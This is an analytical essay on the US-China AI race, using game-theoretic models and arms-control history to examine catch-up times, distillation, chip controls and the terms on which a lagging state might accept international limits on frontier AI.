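One important form of diffusion is distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a stronger one. According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated ways of distilling American models. Distillation may also explain uneven results like Kimi K3's, as The Decoder suggested, since a model trained on another's answers may do better on familiar tasks than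 on new ones. The American government calls some of this theft, while a commentary from China's Fudan University, *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique. Distillation works best when there is a much stronger model to copy, so it should bring a lagging state close to parity but not past it.

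Gan also estimated how far restrictions would lengthen a twelve-month catch-up time. Cutting the lagging state's own research speed by 25 percent, roughly what chip controls might do, raises it to 13.5 months. Halving the growth of its research capacity raises it to 13.3 months, and halving diffusion raises it to 14.9. These measures are drastic, but each adds less than three months. The model may understate the effect of chip controls, though, because it assumes diffusion continues at the same rate however few chips the lagging state has. A company that knows how to build a large model still needs the chips to train it.

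Recent reports suggest that the shortage does slow Chinese companies. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, and expects that interval to stretch to 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Chinese chipmakers do not make up the shortfall, because AI companies "can't get the volume", as the analyst Paul Triolo told Egypt Independent. Some of the shortage is Beijing's choice, since Washington has approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip but China had not officially allowed companies to import it. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the American think tank CNAS, describes ways around the controls, including smuggling chips and using foreign hardware remotely.

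China might still catch up with a halted United States faster than Gan's main example suggests. In that example, the lagging state does as much research of its own as 1.7 percent of the leading state's computing power would support. China has about 19 percent as much high-end computing power as the United States. In Gan's closest case, where the figure is about 18 percent, a six-month lag takes 7.6 months to close. The comparison is rough because the 19 percent figure covers all uses of high-end AI chips, not just research on the best models.

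### AI that speeds up AI research

Gan's scenario runs from when an AI system can automate the engineering side of machine learning to when one surpasses human scientists in every field. As AI gets better at AI research over this period, the research becomes ten times as productive for the same computing power. At full speed the period lasts 18 months. The first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half about three.

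Suppose a lagging state stays exactly six months behind on this path. On a scale where the stretch runs from 0 to 1, Gan's formulas put the gap at 0.06 when the leading state begins and 0.71 when it finishes, a twelvefold increase with no change in the lag. At that point the race would look lost to the lagging state, because its rival would have superhuman scientists while its own systems had covered less than a third of the distance, yet it would have such scientists too six months later.

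Whether the lead becomes permanent depends on what happens during those months. Gan's main scenario explicitly assumes that the danger from both programmes ends when one state finishes, for instance because the winner intervenes against the other's programme. If the winner did nothing, the lagging state would finish later. Diffusion could also stop. In the model, a wider gap means faster diffusion because there is more to copy. But if the leading state kept its best systems inside a few laboratories and used them only for research, its rival would have nothing to distil. The lagging state would then depend on its own research, where having fewer chips would be a greater disadvantage if AI systems did most of that research.

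A state that expects AI to speed up AI development in this way can reasonably believe that the gap is about to become permanent, and that the next year or two matter more than the following twenty. That belief depends on a very uncertain forecast. Gan cites published forecasts for this period with medians of 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years. Over 15 years, a lagging state would have time to build its own chip industry.

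### Why a government might be wrong

The American and Chinese governments have different evidence about how far Chinese models lag. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and tested the strongest American models with some of their safeguards switched off. Chinese officials can study their own companies' unreleased models, but they probably see only the public versions of American ones. They are therefore likely to underestimate the lag, and the published scores would not correct this error. Washington may overestimate the lag if a Chinese laboratory is withholding a strong model.

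Nobody has observed a catch-up time, because no leading state has ever halted AI development. Governments can only infer it from the lag and guesses about diffusion, and a six-month lag is compatible with a catch-up time of anywhere from about six months to a year.

A steady lag is also weak evidence about whether a state will reach parity. Suppose a government is 80 percent sure that its researchers will overtake the leading state's within ten years, and that the lag will hold steady for now whether or not the government is right. Three years at seven months behind then gives it no reason to change its mind. The leading state can take the same figure as a sign that its lead is secure. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that states' incentives on entering an agreement may depend sensitively on the gap, and assumes that the seven-month American lead will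 continue. That assumption is a sensible starting point for planning, but a new source of chips or a loss of access to American models could make it wrong within a year.

Beliefs that follow the news may change too quickly. In early October 2026, China Daily reported the smallest gap on record. Seven weeks later, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, ageing chips and the crackdown on distillation. Both stories may be accurate, since the first describes released models and the second is a forecast. The forecast depends partly on how strictly the United States enforces its controls, so the Chinese government has to predict that too when judging whether it will catch up.

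## Accept a limit now or wait to catch up

A lagging state that expects to catch up loses something by signing a limit, and its reservation share measures how much compensation it will want. The leading state has a reservation share too, and if the two add up to more than the whole, no limit can satisfy both.

### The lagging state's price

Suppose AI gives two states a combined benefit of 1 a year. The lagging state gets 0.3 while it is behind and 0.5 once it catches up. Racing reduces its payoff by 0.05 a year throughout, leaving 0.25 while it is behind and 0.45 at parity. It reaches parity at a yearly rate h, so the average wait is 1/h years. Racing also causes a catastrophe that ends all payoffs, at a yearly rate λ. A limit gives the state a fixed share forever, with no racing losses and no risk of catastrophe.

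At a discount rate r, racing is worth

0.25/(r + λ + h) + h/(r + λ + h) × 0.45/(r + λ)

The term with 0.25 is what the state earns until it catches up or a catastrophe happens. The term with 0.45 is the value of parity, marked down for the wait and for the chance of a catastrophe on the way. A fixed share s is worth s/r, so the reservation share is r times this sum, which simplifies to

s = r/(r + λ) × [0.25 + 0.2 × h/(r + λ + h)]

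The bracket is the state's average yearly income from racing. It lies between 0.25, for a state that never catches up, and 0.45, for one that catches up immediately. The fraction in front lowers this average to account for the risk of catastrophe and equals 1 when racing is safe.

| Discount rate | Average wait for parity | Reservation share if racing is safe | Reservation share with a 2 percent yearly danger |
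|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 2 years | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| 5 percent | 20 years | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| 50 percent | 2 years | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| 50 percent | 20 years | 0.27 | 0.26 |

A state that expects to catch up sooner always wants a larger share in return for accepting a limit. Cutting the average wait from 20 years to 2 adds between 0.06 and 0.08 to the share it wants, at either discount rate and with or without danger. The direction would be the same for any values in which parity is worth more to the state than being behind.

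The effect of patience depends on how dangerous racing is. When racing is safe, a patient state that expects parity in two years wants 0.43 and an impatient one wants 0.35, because the patient state gives more weight to the years after it catches up. When racing carries a 2 percent yearly danger of catastrophe, the patient state wants 0.30 and the impatient one wants 0.33, because the patient state would lose decades of benefits that the impatient state hardly counts. In this illustration, the patient state wants less than the impatient one once the danger passes about 1.3 percent a year.

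The change is not steady, though. At a 2 percent danger, a state that discounts at 20 percent a year wants 0.35, more than either of the others. A moderately patient government values parity enough to hold out for it, but cares too little about the distant future for the risk of losing that future to deter it.

A simple pause would leave the lagging state where it is, with 0.3. If racing is safe, a state that discounts at 5 percent refuses the pause if it expects parity in less than 60 years, and one that discounts at 50 percent refuses if it expects parity in less than six. If racing carries the 2 percent danger, the patient state refuses only if it expects parity within about two and a half years, and the impatient one only within about four.

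These figures assume that a state that refuses the limit will race forever. It may instead hope to race until it catches up and then accept a limit that gives it half. According to Time, American advocates of arms control during the Cold War thought the Soviet Union wanted parity first so that it would not have to negotiate from weakness. If the lagging state can count on an even limit at parity, its reservation share today becomes (0.25r + 0.5h)/(r + λ + h). With a 2 percent danger and a two-year wait, that is 0.46 for the patient state and 0.37 for the impatient one.

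When a lagging state can accept a limit later, patience makes it ask for more to accept one now. This holds even though racing is dangerous, because the danger lasts only until the limit begins. The danger would have to reach 50 percent a year before a patient state asked for less than an impatient one. So a patient lagging state asks for little only if it believes that refusing today means racing permanently. If the leading state promises to keep its offer open, the lagging state has a reason to wait.

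Limits can also collapse. Suppose one does so at a yearly rate k. If both states then return to the race where they left it, the reservation share does not change, because the lagging state gets back the prospects it gave up. But if the collapse leaves the lagging state worse off by D, for instance because its rival advanced in secret, its reservation share rises by k × D. If the limit lasts ten years on average (k = 0.1) and D is 1, the reservation share rises by 0.1.

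A state that is confident of recovering expects a smaller D and asks for a smaller premium. But the same confidence usually makes it expect to catch up sooner without a limit, and that shorter wait adds 0.06 to 0.08 to the total it asks for. Confidence therefore lowers the total only if it reduces the premium by more than that.

### The leading state's price

Now give the leading state the rest of the benefits: 0.7 while it is ahead and 0.5 after the lagging state draws level. It pays the same 0.05 a year to race and faces the same danger. Its reservation share is

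r/(r + λ) × [0.65 − 0.2 × h/(r + λ + h)]

Expecting the lagging state to catch up raises its reservation share and lowers the leading state's by the same amount. If the two states agree about the future and are equally patient, their reservation shares add up to 0.9 × r/(r + λ), which is always less than 1, so some division is acceptable to both however quickly the gap is closing. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) reaches the same conclusion about fighting in general. Because fighting is costly, there is nearly always a settlement that both sides would prefer. Rational states fail to reach it mainly because they hide what they know about their own strength and resolve, or because the commitment problem stops them.

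The table gives the range of possible deals for two states that discount at 5 percent, when racing is safe and both expect the same wait.

| Average wait for parity | Least the lagging state accepts | Most the leading state concedes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| 20 years | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 100 years | 0.28 | 0.38 |

A pause that leaves the lagging state with 0.3 falls inside the range only in the last row, where the lagging state has almost no hope of catching up. In the other rows, the leading state would have to hand over part of its benefits every year, and the commitment problem makes that promise hard to believe. Danger makes the range much wider. With a danger of 2 percent a year, the ranges are 0.30 to 0.66, 0.24 to 0.60 and 0.20 to 0.55, so a pause without transfers is acceptable in the last two cases and just misses the range in the first.

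Timing is a bigger obstacle to agreement than the size of the range. Suppose racing is safe and a leading state with 0.7 can get a pause that freezes the gap. If the leading state expects the lagging state to draw level in two years, the pause is worth 0.23 a year more to it than its reservation share, and the lagging state loses 0.13. If it expects that to take a century, the pause is worth only 0.08 more, and the lagging state gains 0.02. The lagging state wants a limit least when the leading state wants one most, which is when the leading state fears that its rival will overtake it.

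If a leading state that dismissed limits for years suddenly proposes one, the lagging state may conclude that its rival has become more pessimistic about its own prospects. Ma Jihua drew a similar inference from American calls to slow down. But a leading state that sincerely feared catastrophe would make the same proposal, so the lagging state cannot infer the motive from the proposal alone. An offer to give up some of the lead would be better evidence of fear.

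If nobody accepts its terms, a leading state in this position may prefer to use its lead before losing it, as in Powell's account of shifting power.

### When both expect to come out ahead

So far both states have held the same belief about h. Suppose instead that the lagging state expects parity in two years while the leading state expects to stay ahead for good. If racing is safe and both discount at 5 percent, the lagging state wants at least 0.43 and the leading state at least 0.65. These add up to 1.08, so no division satisfies both. If the leading state expects parity in 20 years, the two minimums add up to 0.98, which leaves 0.02 to bargain over.

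Political scientists call this mutual optimism. It matters most to patient states, because the disagreement is about the future. If two states discount at 50 percent and disagree just as sharply, the smallest shares they would accept add up to 1.00, so they could just about settle. Danger also makes a settlement easier. With a 2 percent yearly danger, the patient pair's smallest acceptable shares fall to 0.30 and 0.46. That leaves almost a quarter of the benefits to divide, even though each state is still sure the other is wrong about the race.

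A lagging state has an obvious reason to exaggerate its prospects, which can keep optimistic states from agreeing on a common estimate by sharing what they know. Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, describe how this can make rational bargaining fail. In their model, one state makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer without knowing whether its opponent is strong or weak. A generous offer would satisfy either kind of opponent, while a smaller one concedes less to a weak opponent but leads to war with a strong one.

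Their model fits the illustration if the lagging state knows whether it needs about two years or about 20 to reach parity, and the leading state does not. When racing is safe, an offer of 0.43 always succeeds, while an offer of 0.35 succeeds only if the lagging state is slow. The leading state does better with the higher offer only if it thinks the chance that its rival is fast is above 45 percent. If racing carries a 2 percent yearly danger, the offers fall to 0.30 and 0.24, and the higher offer is better once that chance reaches about 16 percent. The threshold is lower because a failed offer then risks far more than a few years of racing costs. In both cases, talks fail when the leading state thinks its rival is probably slow but the rival is fast.

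Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay argued in 2007 that mutual optimism cannot explain war between rational states. In their models, either side could guarantee peace by choosing to negotiate. Slantchev and Tarar reply that this assumption lets a state impose peace on an opponent that strictly prefers to fight, and that this is why war does not occur in those models. Their reply is convincing for AI limits, because a government cannot impose a limit on a rival that would rather race.

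Two governments might look at the same benchmark scores and still expect different things, so disagreement doesn't require private information. *Waiting to Persuade* (Yildiz 2004) studies bargainers who start with different beliefs. Two people divide a dollar, and in each period chance decides who makes the offer, an advantage that represents bargaining power. Each expects to make the offer more often than the other thinks they will. Both revise their beliefs as they see who is chosen.

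Optimistic sides in a long negotiation delay agreement when each hopes to persuade the other. Each expects events to prove it right, and expects the other to notice and give in. They settle once learning slows down, well before their beliefs have converged, and if they are patient enough the delay can be arbitrarily long. If neither side expects the other to change its mind, waiting brings nothing and they settle immediately, even if both are optimistic.

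Under Yildiz's main condition, the two sides are sure to have settled by the time their combined optimism falls more slowly in a period than the rate at which they discount the next one. For example, suppose each side expects to make 80 percent of the offers and holds that belief as firmly as if it had already seen ten rounds. At a discount rate of 5 percent a period, the model guarantees that they settle at once. At 2 percent it guarantees only that they settle within six periods, and at 0.5 percent within 24. If each period of delay also brought a 3 percent chance of a disaster that destroyed the dollar they are dividing, and both sides believed this, they would settle at once at the 2 percent rate too.

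In an AI race, both sides may put off a deal because they expect a year or two of evidence to improve their terms. A lagging state may expect its new chips to show that it can keep pace, while the leading state may expect its export controls to show that it cannot. The delay would be longer if both sides were open to changing their minds than if their beliefs were firm, because each could hope that the evidence would persuade the other. In the model, bargainers who wait lose only time, but a state that waits in an AI race also gives its rival time to advance.

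Simsek and Yildiz add in *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining* that optimistic parties delay agreement when they expect bargaining power to become more durable. A coming election can cause gridlock because each side hopes to win it and then negotiate from a position that will last. States that expect the next generation of AI to settle their relative positions for years would have a similar reason to wait for it before accepting limits.

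In the model in Kydd's *Arms Races and Arms Control* (2000), arms races happen when two states have a conflict of interest and are unsure whether one of them can sustain higher spending. He finds that arms control is hardest to achieve when states most need it, during a dispute in which uncertainty could lead to war. He also finds that an arms race may make war less likely, because it shows who can keep up and so settles the disagreement. That benefit is weaker for AI if the race itself causes the catastrophe.

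### Four strategic worlds

In the illustration, a state is either behind or level. Roussel and colleagues let the size of the gap vary but leave out time, so a frontrunner and a laggard each choose once whether to race or pause. They describe four "strategic worlds," which differ in which outcomes are stable. In Safe Harmony both states pause, and in Preemption both race. In Trust, both pausing and both racing are stable. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races.

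A safe win is worth 1 to a state, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Both states lose C if the winner loses control of AI. The winner has a 15 percent chance of losing control if it raced and no chance if it paused. The frontrunner's chance of winning depends on its lead and on σ, a parameter for technological uncertainty. Racing against a pausing rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ), or about 4.5 when σ is 0.1.

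Let q be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formulas in the paper's appendix imply that a state pauses if its rival pauses and C is above 5.18q − 1, and pauses even if its rival races when C is above 19.7q − 1. The table shows the results for the four worlds at three sizes of lead.

| Frontrunner's chance of winning | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
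|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | C above 8.9 |
| 73 percent | C below 2.8 | C from 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | C above 4.3 |
| 88 percent | C below 1.4 | Never | C from 1.4 to 3.6 | C above 3.6 |

With these values, Subversion occurs only if the frontrunner's chance of winning is above about 79 percent. The laggard in the bottom row has a 12 percent chance of winning if both pause and a 38 percent chance if it races while the frontrunner pauses. It races in that case unless it considers a loss of control more than 3.6 times as bad as winning is good. Fudenberg and Koh's follower behaves similarly, always racing until it catches up.

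Subversion makes a limit harder to arrange, because the laggard benefits from the frontrunner's restraint without signing and so has no reason to sign. In one of Gan's simulations, the probability of a catastrophe anywhere is 80 percent if both states race at full speed, 29 percent if only the leading state pauses for a year to do safety research, and 27 percent if both do. The laggard's participation would therefore add very little safety in the first year. It would matter afterwards, because the leading state cannot pause alone for more than 12 months without losing its lead. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when one state finishes, which makes the unilateral pause look safer than it is.

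Roussel and colleagues find that a smaller winner's advantage, W, makes a mutual pause easier. At parity, cutting W from 1 to 0.7 lowers the cost at which a mutual pause becomes stable from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling σ to 0.2 has almost the same effect, because neither state can be sure that a sprint would succeed. Doubling σ also lowers the cost at which a state would pause alone, from 8.9 to 2.2.

The model assumes that when both states pause, one of them still wins, safely, and the laggard keeps its 12 or 50 percent chance of being the winner. A real pause that kept the laggard behind indefinitely would remove that chance, so the laggard would probably be harder to persuade than the thresholds suggest. The model also assumes that states cannot take a middle course, such as racing with more safety work, and that C is the same for both.

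The 15 percent risk figure comes from surveys of AI researchers, but it also sets how much speed a state gains by racing. If the risk were 30 percent, racing would be twice as dangerous and much faster. At parity, a mutual pause would then become stable at a cost of only 0.6, but a state would pause alone only at a cost above 21. The width of the Trust world therefore depends heavily on an untested link between danger and speed.

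Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are starting to rate C more highly, which would move the rivalry towards worlds where both sides pause. They cite experts' open letters, polls in which about 60 percent of Americans supported a pause, and the safety institutes that governments set up from 2023. This evidence shows that concern has spread, but it reveals little about how a head of government weighs a loss of control against losing to a rival. Each state plays only once in the model, so the model cannot distinguish a government that fears catastrophe from one that merely cares about a more distant future.

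### Whether near parity helps

Roussel and colleagues describe Preemption as dominant near parity, where the temptation to sprint is greatest, but their formulas give more mixed results. A mutual pause becomes possible at a lower severity of catastrophe when the two states are level than when the frontrunner has a 73 percent chance of winning, because the laggard, the reluctant party, has more to gain from a safe contest when its chance is even. But near parity each state needs to trust the other over a very wide range of severities. A large lead makes that trust unnecessary, because the frontrunner is willing to pause alone and the laggard either follows or races anyway.

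In the yearly illustration, parity also simplifies the terms. Each state would get half the benefits, the split it could expect from racing, and neither would have to hand over benefits every year. The state that was behind no longer gains by waiting, and the other has no lead to protect.

An equal split of control also reduces the incentive to cheat. Under Gan's even split, a 32 percent chance of discovery is enough to deter a breakout. If a pause instead left the lagging state with 30 percent of control, compliance would be worth 1.78 to that state, while a breakout would be worth 3.2 if it succeeded and 0.52 if it was discovered. Deterring a breakout would then require a 53 percent chance of discovery and about twice as much monitoring. The leading state, with 70 percent of control, would have nothing to gain from a breakout, because compliance would be worth 3.22 to it, slightly more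 than a successful breakout.

Near parity also gives the leading state less time to answer a breakout. In Gan's model, a lagging state six months behind but with equal computing power would catch a halted leader in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterrence would need about 2.7 times as much monitoring. With these numbers, the shorter response time outweighs the weaker temptation to break out, so near parity makes a limit easier to agree on but somewhat harder to keep. This result depends on Gan's illustrative values for survival and control.

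### An experiment on falling behind

The theory predicts that a state that is behind will be the one to refuse restraint. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, looked for a similar pattern in people. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each person playing a company in a race for technological supremacy. Their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

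In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step. Unsafe moved a player forward one and a half steps and earned 1.4 more points that round, whatever the other player did. After the fifth round, each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. When the game ended, the player with more steps won 100 points, worth £2. A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

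Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions, that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that people's general taste for risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither. Players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time in both groups, and their willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices in the race. The 10 percent group, added later, chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time.

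The finding in the title comes from unplanned analyses. The clearest pattern was imitation, as players were much more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. The evidence about race position is weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player trailed by raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 27 percent in one version of the analysis, though chance could explain this (p = 0.113). Adjusting for each player's first-round choice raised the figure to 34 percent, which was barely statistically significant by the usual threshold (p = 0.048).

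A simpler version, which assumes that position has the same effect whatever the players did last, gives weak evidence of the opposite, with players who were ahead choosing Unsafe slightly more often. This may be because players who prefer Unsafe move faster, so they get ahead and keep choosing it. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against interpreting their estimates as the effect of one round's choice on the next.

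The experiment comes closest to a limit in force when both players have just chosen Safe, because neither is gaining on the other and the trailing player stays behind. If the result is real, restraint is most likely to break down when it keeps one side behind. But one fragile result from strangers playing for a few pounds is weak evidence for that. In the game, only the winner bore the risk, whereas a lagging state that races endangers itself and its rival, and may also suffer from a catastrophe that the leading state causes. The players also couldn't negotiate, so none of them had to decide what share of the prize would make it worth giving up the chance to catch up.

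## Which kinds of limit a lagging state can accept

The players in that experiment could only choose Safe or Unsafe, but governments can also negotiate what a limit allows each side. Suppose the leading state has 100 units of computing power, and the lagging state has 40 and can add 40 a year. A freeze would hold them at 100 and 40 for good. A common ceiling of 120 would let both grow to the same level, and the lagging state would reach it after two years. A 5:3 ratio, like the one the 1922 naval treaty set for American and Japanese battleships, would hold the leading state at 100 and let the lagging state grow to 60. A limit that let each state add 10 a year would bring them to 130 and 70 after three years.

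For each limit, the table gives the constant share of the benefits that would be worth as much to the lagging state. It assumes that a state's share of the benefits equals its share of the combined computing power. Under the ceiling, the leading state also adds 40 a year until it reaches 120.

| Limit | Computing power after three years | Value to a lagging state that discounts at 5 percent | Value at 50 percent |
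|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 100 and 40 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 5:3 ratio | 100 and 60 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Equal growth of 10 a year | 130 and 70 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Common ceiling of 120 | 120 and 120 | 0.49 | 0.42 |

The lagging state always likes the ceiling best and the freeze least, and the leading state, which holds the remaining share, ranks these two the other way. How the lagging state ranks the ratio and equal growth depends on its patience. The ratio brings its whole gain within six months, while equal growth takes five years to raise the lagging state's share as far and then keeps raising it. The lagging state therefore prefers equal growth if it discounts at less than about 14 percent a year, and the ratio if it discounts at more. States that differ in patience can therefore gain from a trade. If the leading state discounts at 50 percent and the lagging state at 5 percent, both do better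 under equal growth than under the ratio.

The limits that both states would sign depend on how soon they expect parity. In the earlier illustration, both states discount at 5 percent. If racing is safe and both expect parity in two years, the lagging state wants at least 0.43 and the leading state will concede up to 0.53. Only the ceiling falls in that range. If they expect parity in 20 years, the range is 0.35 to 0.45, so the ratio and equal growth fit, but the ceiling gives the lagging state more than the leading state will concede. If they expect it in a century, the freeze and the ratio fit. The choice of limit matters much less if racing carries a 2 percent yearly danger, because both states would then accept all four limits if they expect parity in 20 years or more, and all but the freeze if they expect it in two.

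The ceiling is worth this much only to a lagging state that can build up to it. If chip controls held the state's growth to 5 units a year, it would need 16 years to reach 120. Ranking the limits by safety also gives a different order, since the freeze allows 140 units in total, the ceiling allows 240, and equal growth has no maximum.

Actual proposals mix these types. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning any training run above 10^24 operations and monitoring runs above 10^22. The ban is a common ceiling that applies equally to everyone, but it is lower than what companies have already done. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the limit, and training an open model from OpenAI took about five times. The leading state could no longer use its larger data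 centres for larger training runs, and Scher and colleagues accept that their plan gives up the American lead. But the plan preserves access to current AI, so the country with more chips could still run more copies of it.

### Grace periods, review dates and guarantees

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Article 5 let a developing country delay its obligations by ten years if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled chemicals per person a year. Rich countries had to stop using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the best known of these chemicals, by 1996, and developing countries by 2010.

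The delay alone did not persuade China and India to join. They joined in the early 1990s, after governments agreed in London in 1990 to set up a fund for developing countries' extra costs. The amended text also recognised that these countries' ability to comply would depend on that money and on transfers of technology. The protocol gave countries another reason to join by restricting trade in the chemicals with those that had not. Many developing countries used more CFCs during the grace period, as the text allowed, but had almost stopped using them by 2010. Nearly every country now takes part. It is hard to tell how much of this the grace period achieved, because the money and the trade restrictions also encouraged countries to join and comply.

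The protocol is an imperfect model for AI because ten more years of AI development might give one country a lasting advantage over another, which ten more years of CFCs did not, since refrigerators also work with other chemicals. In the illustration, a freeze with a six-month grace period for the lagging state ends at 100 and 60, which is the 5:3 ratio, while a grace period of 18 months ends in parity. States negotiating the length of the delay would therefore be negotiating the final balance of power.

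A review date makes an unwelcome limit easier to accept, though it should appeal mostly to patient states. Suppose the two states can reopen a limit after three years and, if they cannot agree, go back to racing with the same prospects as before. A lagging state that discounts at 5 percent then bears only 14 percent of the loss it would bear under a permanent limit. One that discounts at 50 percent still bears 78 percent, because it gives little weight to the years after the review.

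Finke suggests raising an agreed limit on computing power in phases, each with its own "relaxation condition". A lagging state would want a say in deciding when each condition is met. A critique of Plan A, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, points out that the scenario has no procedure for such decisions. In one episode, the American and Chinese presidents settle whether to ban a new training method by bargaining, threatening and yelling at each other. A state that would be weaker there has reason to ask for a written veto before accepting the limit.

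Security guarantees are meant to reassure a lagging state that its rival will not exploit its restraint, but a written promise may not be enough. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s in return for assurances from Russia and other states, and Russia invaded it in 2014. Plan A would instead have the United States and China each put data centres where the other could destroy them. The United States would put nearly all of its data centres in Mongolia, and China would put its own in Canada.

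According to the critique, either government could use this power for reasons unrelated to AI. A state whose economy depended less on AI chips might destroy everyone's data centres to gain an advantage. A rival that foresaw this would refuse to sign, because the new vulnerability would be obvious from the first day, while the risk of losing a race is vague and uncertain.

### Sharing discoveries to keep a rival out of the race

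A leading state could also pay its rival to stay out of the race, but because of the commitment problem, the rival has reason to doubt that the payments would last. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), analyses an alternative in which the leading state offers knowledge instead of money. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building bombs.

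In the model, two states decide in each period whether to pay for research. Research may produce a beneficial discovery, and each discovery has some chance of being transformative AI, which ends the race. The winner then gains something in every later period and the loser loses something. Research can also cause an accident or other failure that harms both states. A state that copies a discovery its rival has already tested avoids this risk.

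Under the pact, the lagging state does no research. Each time the leading state makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leading state stops sharing or the lagging state starts researching, both race from then on. The leading state is certain to win and faces fewer accidents caused by its rival. The lagging state gets a growing stock of technology for free.

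Each state has its own reason to break the pact, depending on the size of the gap. A lagging state that is close behind has a good chance of winning and prefers to race. When the lagging state is far behind, the leading state has little to fear from a race and prefers to keep its discoveries to itself. In one of the paper's examples, a state that researches has a 40 percent chance of a discovery in each period, and each discovery has a 10 percent chance of being the decisive one. The lagging state races if it is one discovery behind. Both states keep the pact if it is two behind, and the leading state stops sharing if it is three or more behind.

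Surprisingly, the pact works only when the stakes are high. In the example, losing the race lowers a state's payoff by 4 in every later period. If the loss were only 1, the lagging state would give up the race at any gap, but the leading state would fear defeat so little that it would never share. The narrow range of workable gaps also depends on ordinary discoveries being moderately valuable. If they are worth little, a state that is far enough behind drops out of the race on its own, and if they are worth a great deal, no gap works.

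Sharing discoveries can succeed where money fails because it keeps the lagging state's threat to race credible. If the leading state pays cash instead, the gap widens with each discovery until the threat is no longer credible and the payments stop. The lagging state foresees this and refuses the money. This happens when ordinary discoveries come quickly and transformative AI is far off. Selling the lagging state access to AI systems without explaining how they work would probably have the same weakness as cash, because the gap would keep growing.

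*The IAEA Solution* finds that these pacts do not require either side to monitor the other perfectly. In one version of the model, the lagging state can research in secret and hide its discoveries until it is ready to use them. With some parameter values, it still gains nothing by cheating, for instance when transformative AI is many periods away or accidents are likely or damaging. When it would gain by cheating, the leading state refuses to share anything.

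Unlike a pause, this pact lets the leading state continue, and that state always wins. The pact can prevent a dangerous contest, but it requires the lagging state to give up any chance of parity. A government that expects to catch up soon is in the position of the state one discovery behind. The model also expresses the gap between states as a number of discoveries, which nobody knows how to count, so it is unclear whether a lag of seven months is too small, too large or about right.

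Stafford and Trager test the idea on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The American-Soviet draft of the mid-1960s only banned the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons, several of which were close to being able to build them, objected to a permanent division between states that had them and states that didn't. The final text of 1968 promised these countries the fullest possible exchange of technology for peaceful purposes. This fits the model, in which only a lagging state that could plausibly race gets an offer.

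The fit is imperfect, though. The historian Swango denies that the United States meant the treaty as a trade. Several studies found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek or acquire weapons, although one also found that signing the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. The five recognised nuclear powers also already had nuclear weapons, so the other states were giving up a chance to join them rather than to get there first.

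### What inspections cost each side

In Gan's game, both states pay the same amount for inspections. An unequal limit needs more inspections, as the earlier example with a 30 percent share showed, and leaves the lagging state less to pay for them with. The table applies Gan's formulas to three shares, assuming each state would have the same share in a race. It shows the fewest inspections that would deter a lagging state with a catch-up time of 12 months.

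| Lagging state's share of control | Its gain from the limit | Cost of inspections to each state |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1.50 | 0.86 |
| 40 percent | 1.38 | 1.28 |
| 30 percent | 1.26 | 1.70 |

At 30 percent, the lagging state would rather race than pay. The leading state could not make up the difference, because the two states together would gain 3.0 from the limit and spend 3.4 on inspections. An unequal limit might therefore fail because inspections cost too much, even if the lagging state would accept its terms.

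These figures cover only money, and inspections may also make a state less secure. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. A state will disarm only if it can see that its rival is disarming too, but inspectors who see enough to be sure may also see enough to help plan an attack. A deal is possible only when some level of openness is high enough to reveal cheating and low enough to be safe. Otherwise, states keep arming even though both would prefer a limit.

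Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in Iraq's weapons programmes after 1991, in the great powers' arms competition between the world wars, and in the Cold War. Iraq had given up most of its banned weapons but still obstructed inspectors, partly because it feared that the United States would use what they learned against the regime. On this argument, arms control is still possible when limits are easy to check from a distance, as with missile silos, which satellites could count. Limits on AI are harder to check because a data centre looks the same from above whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

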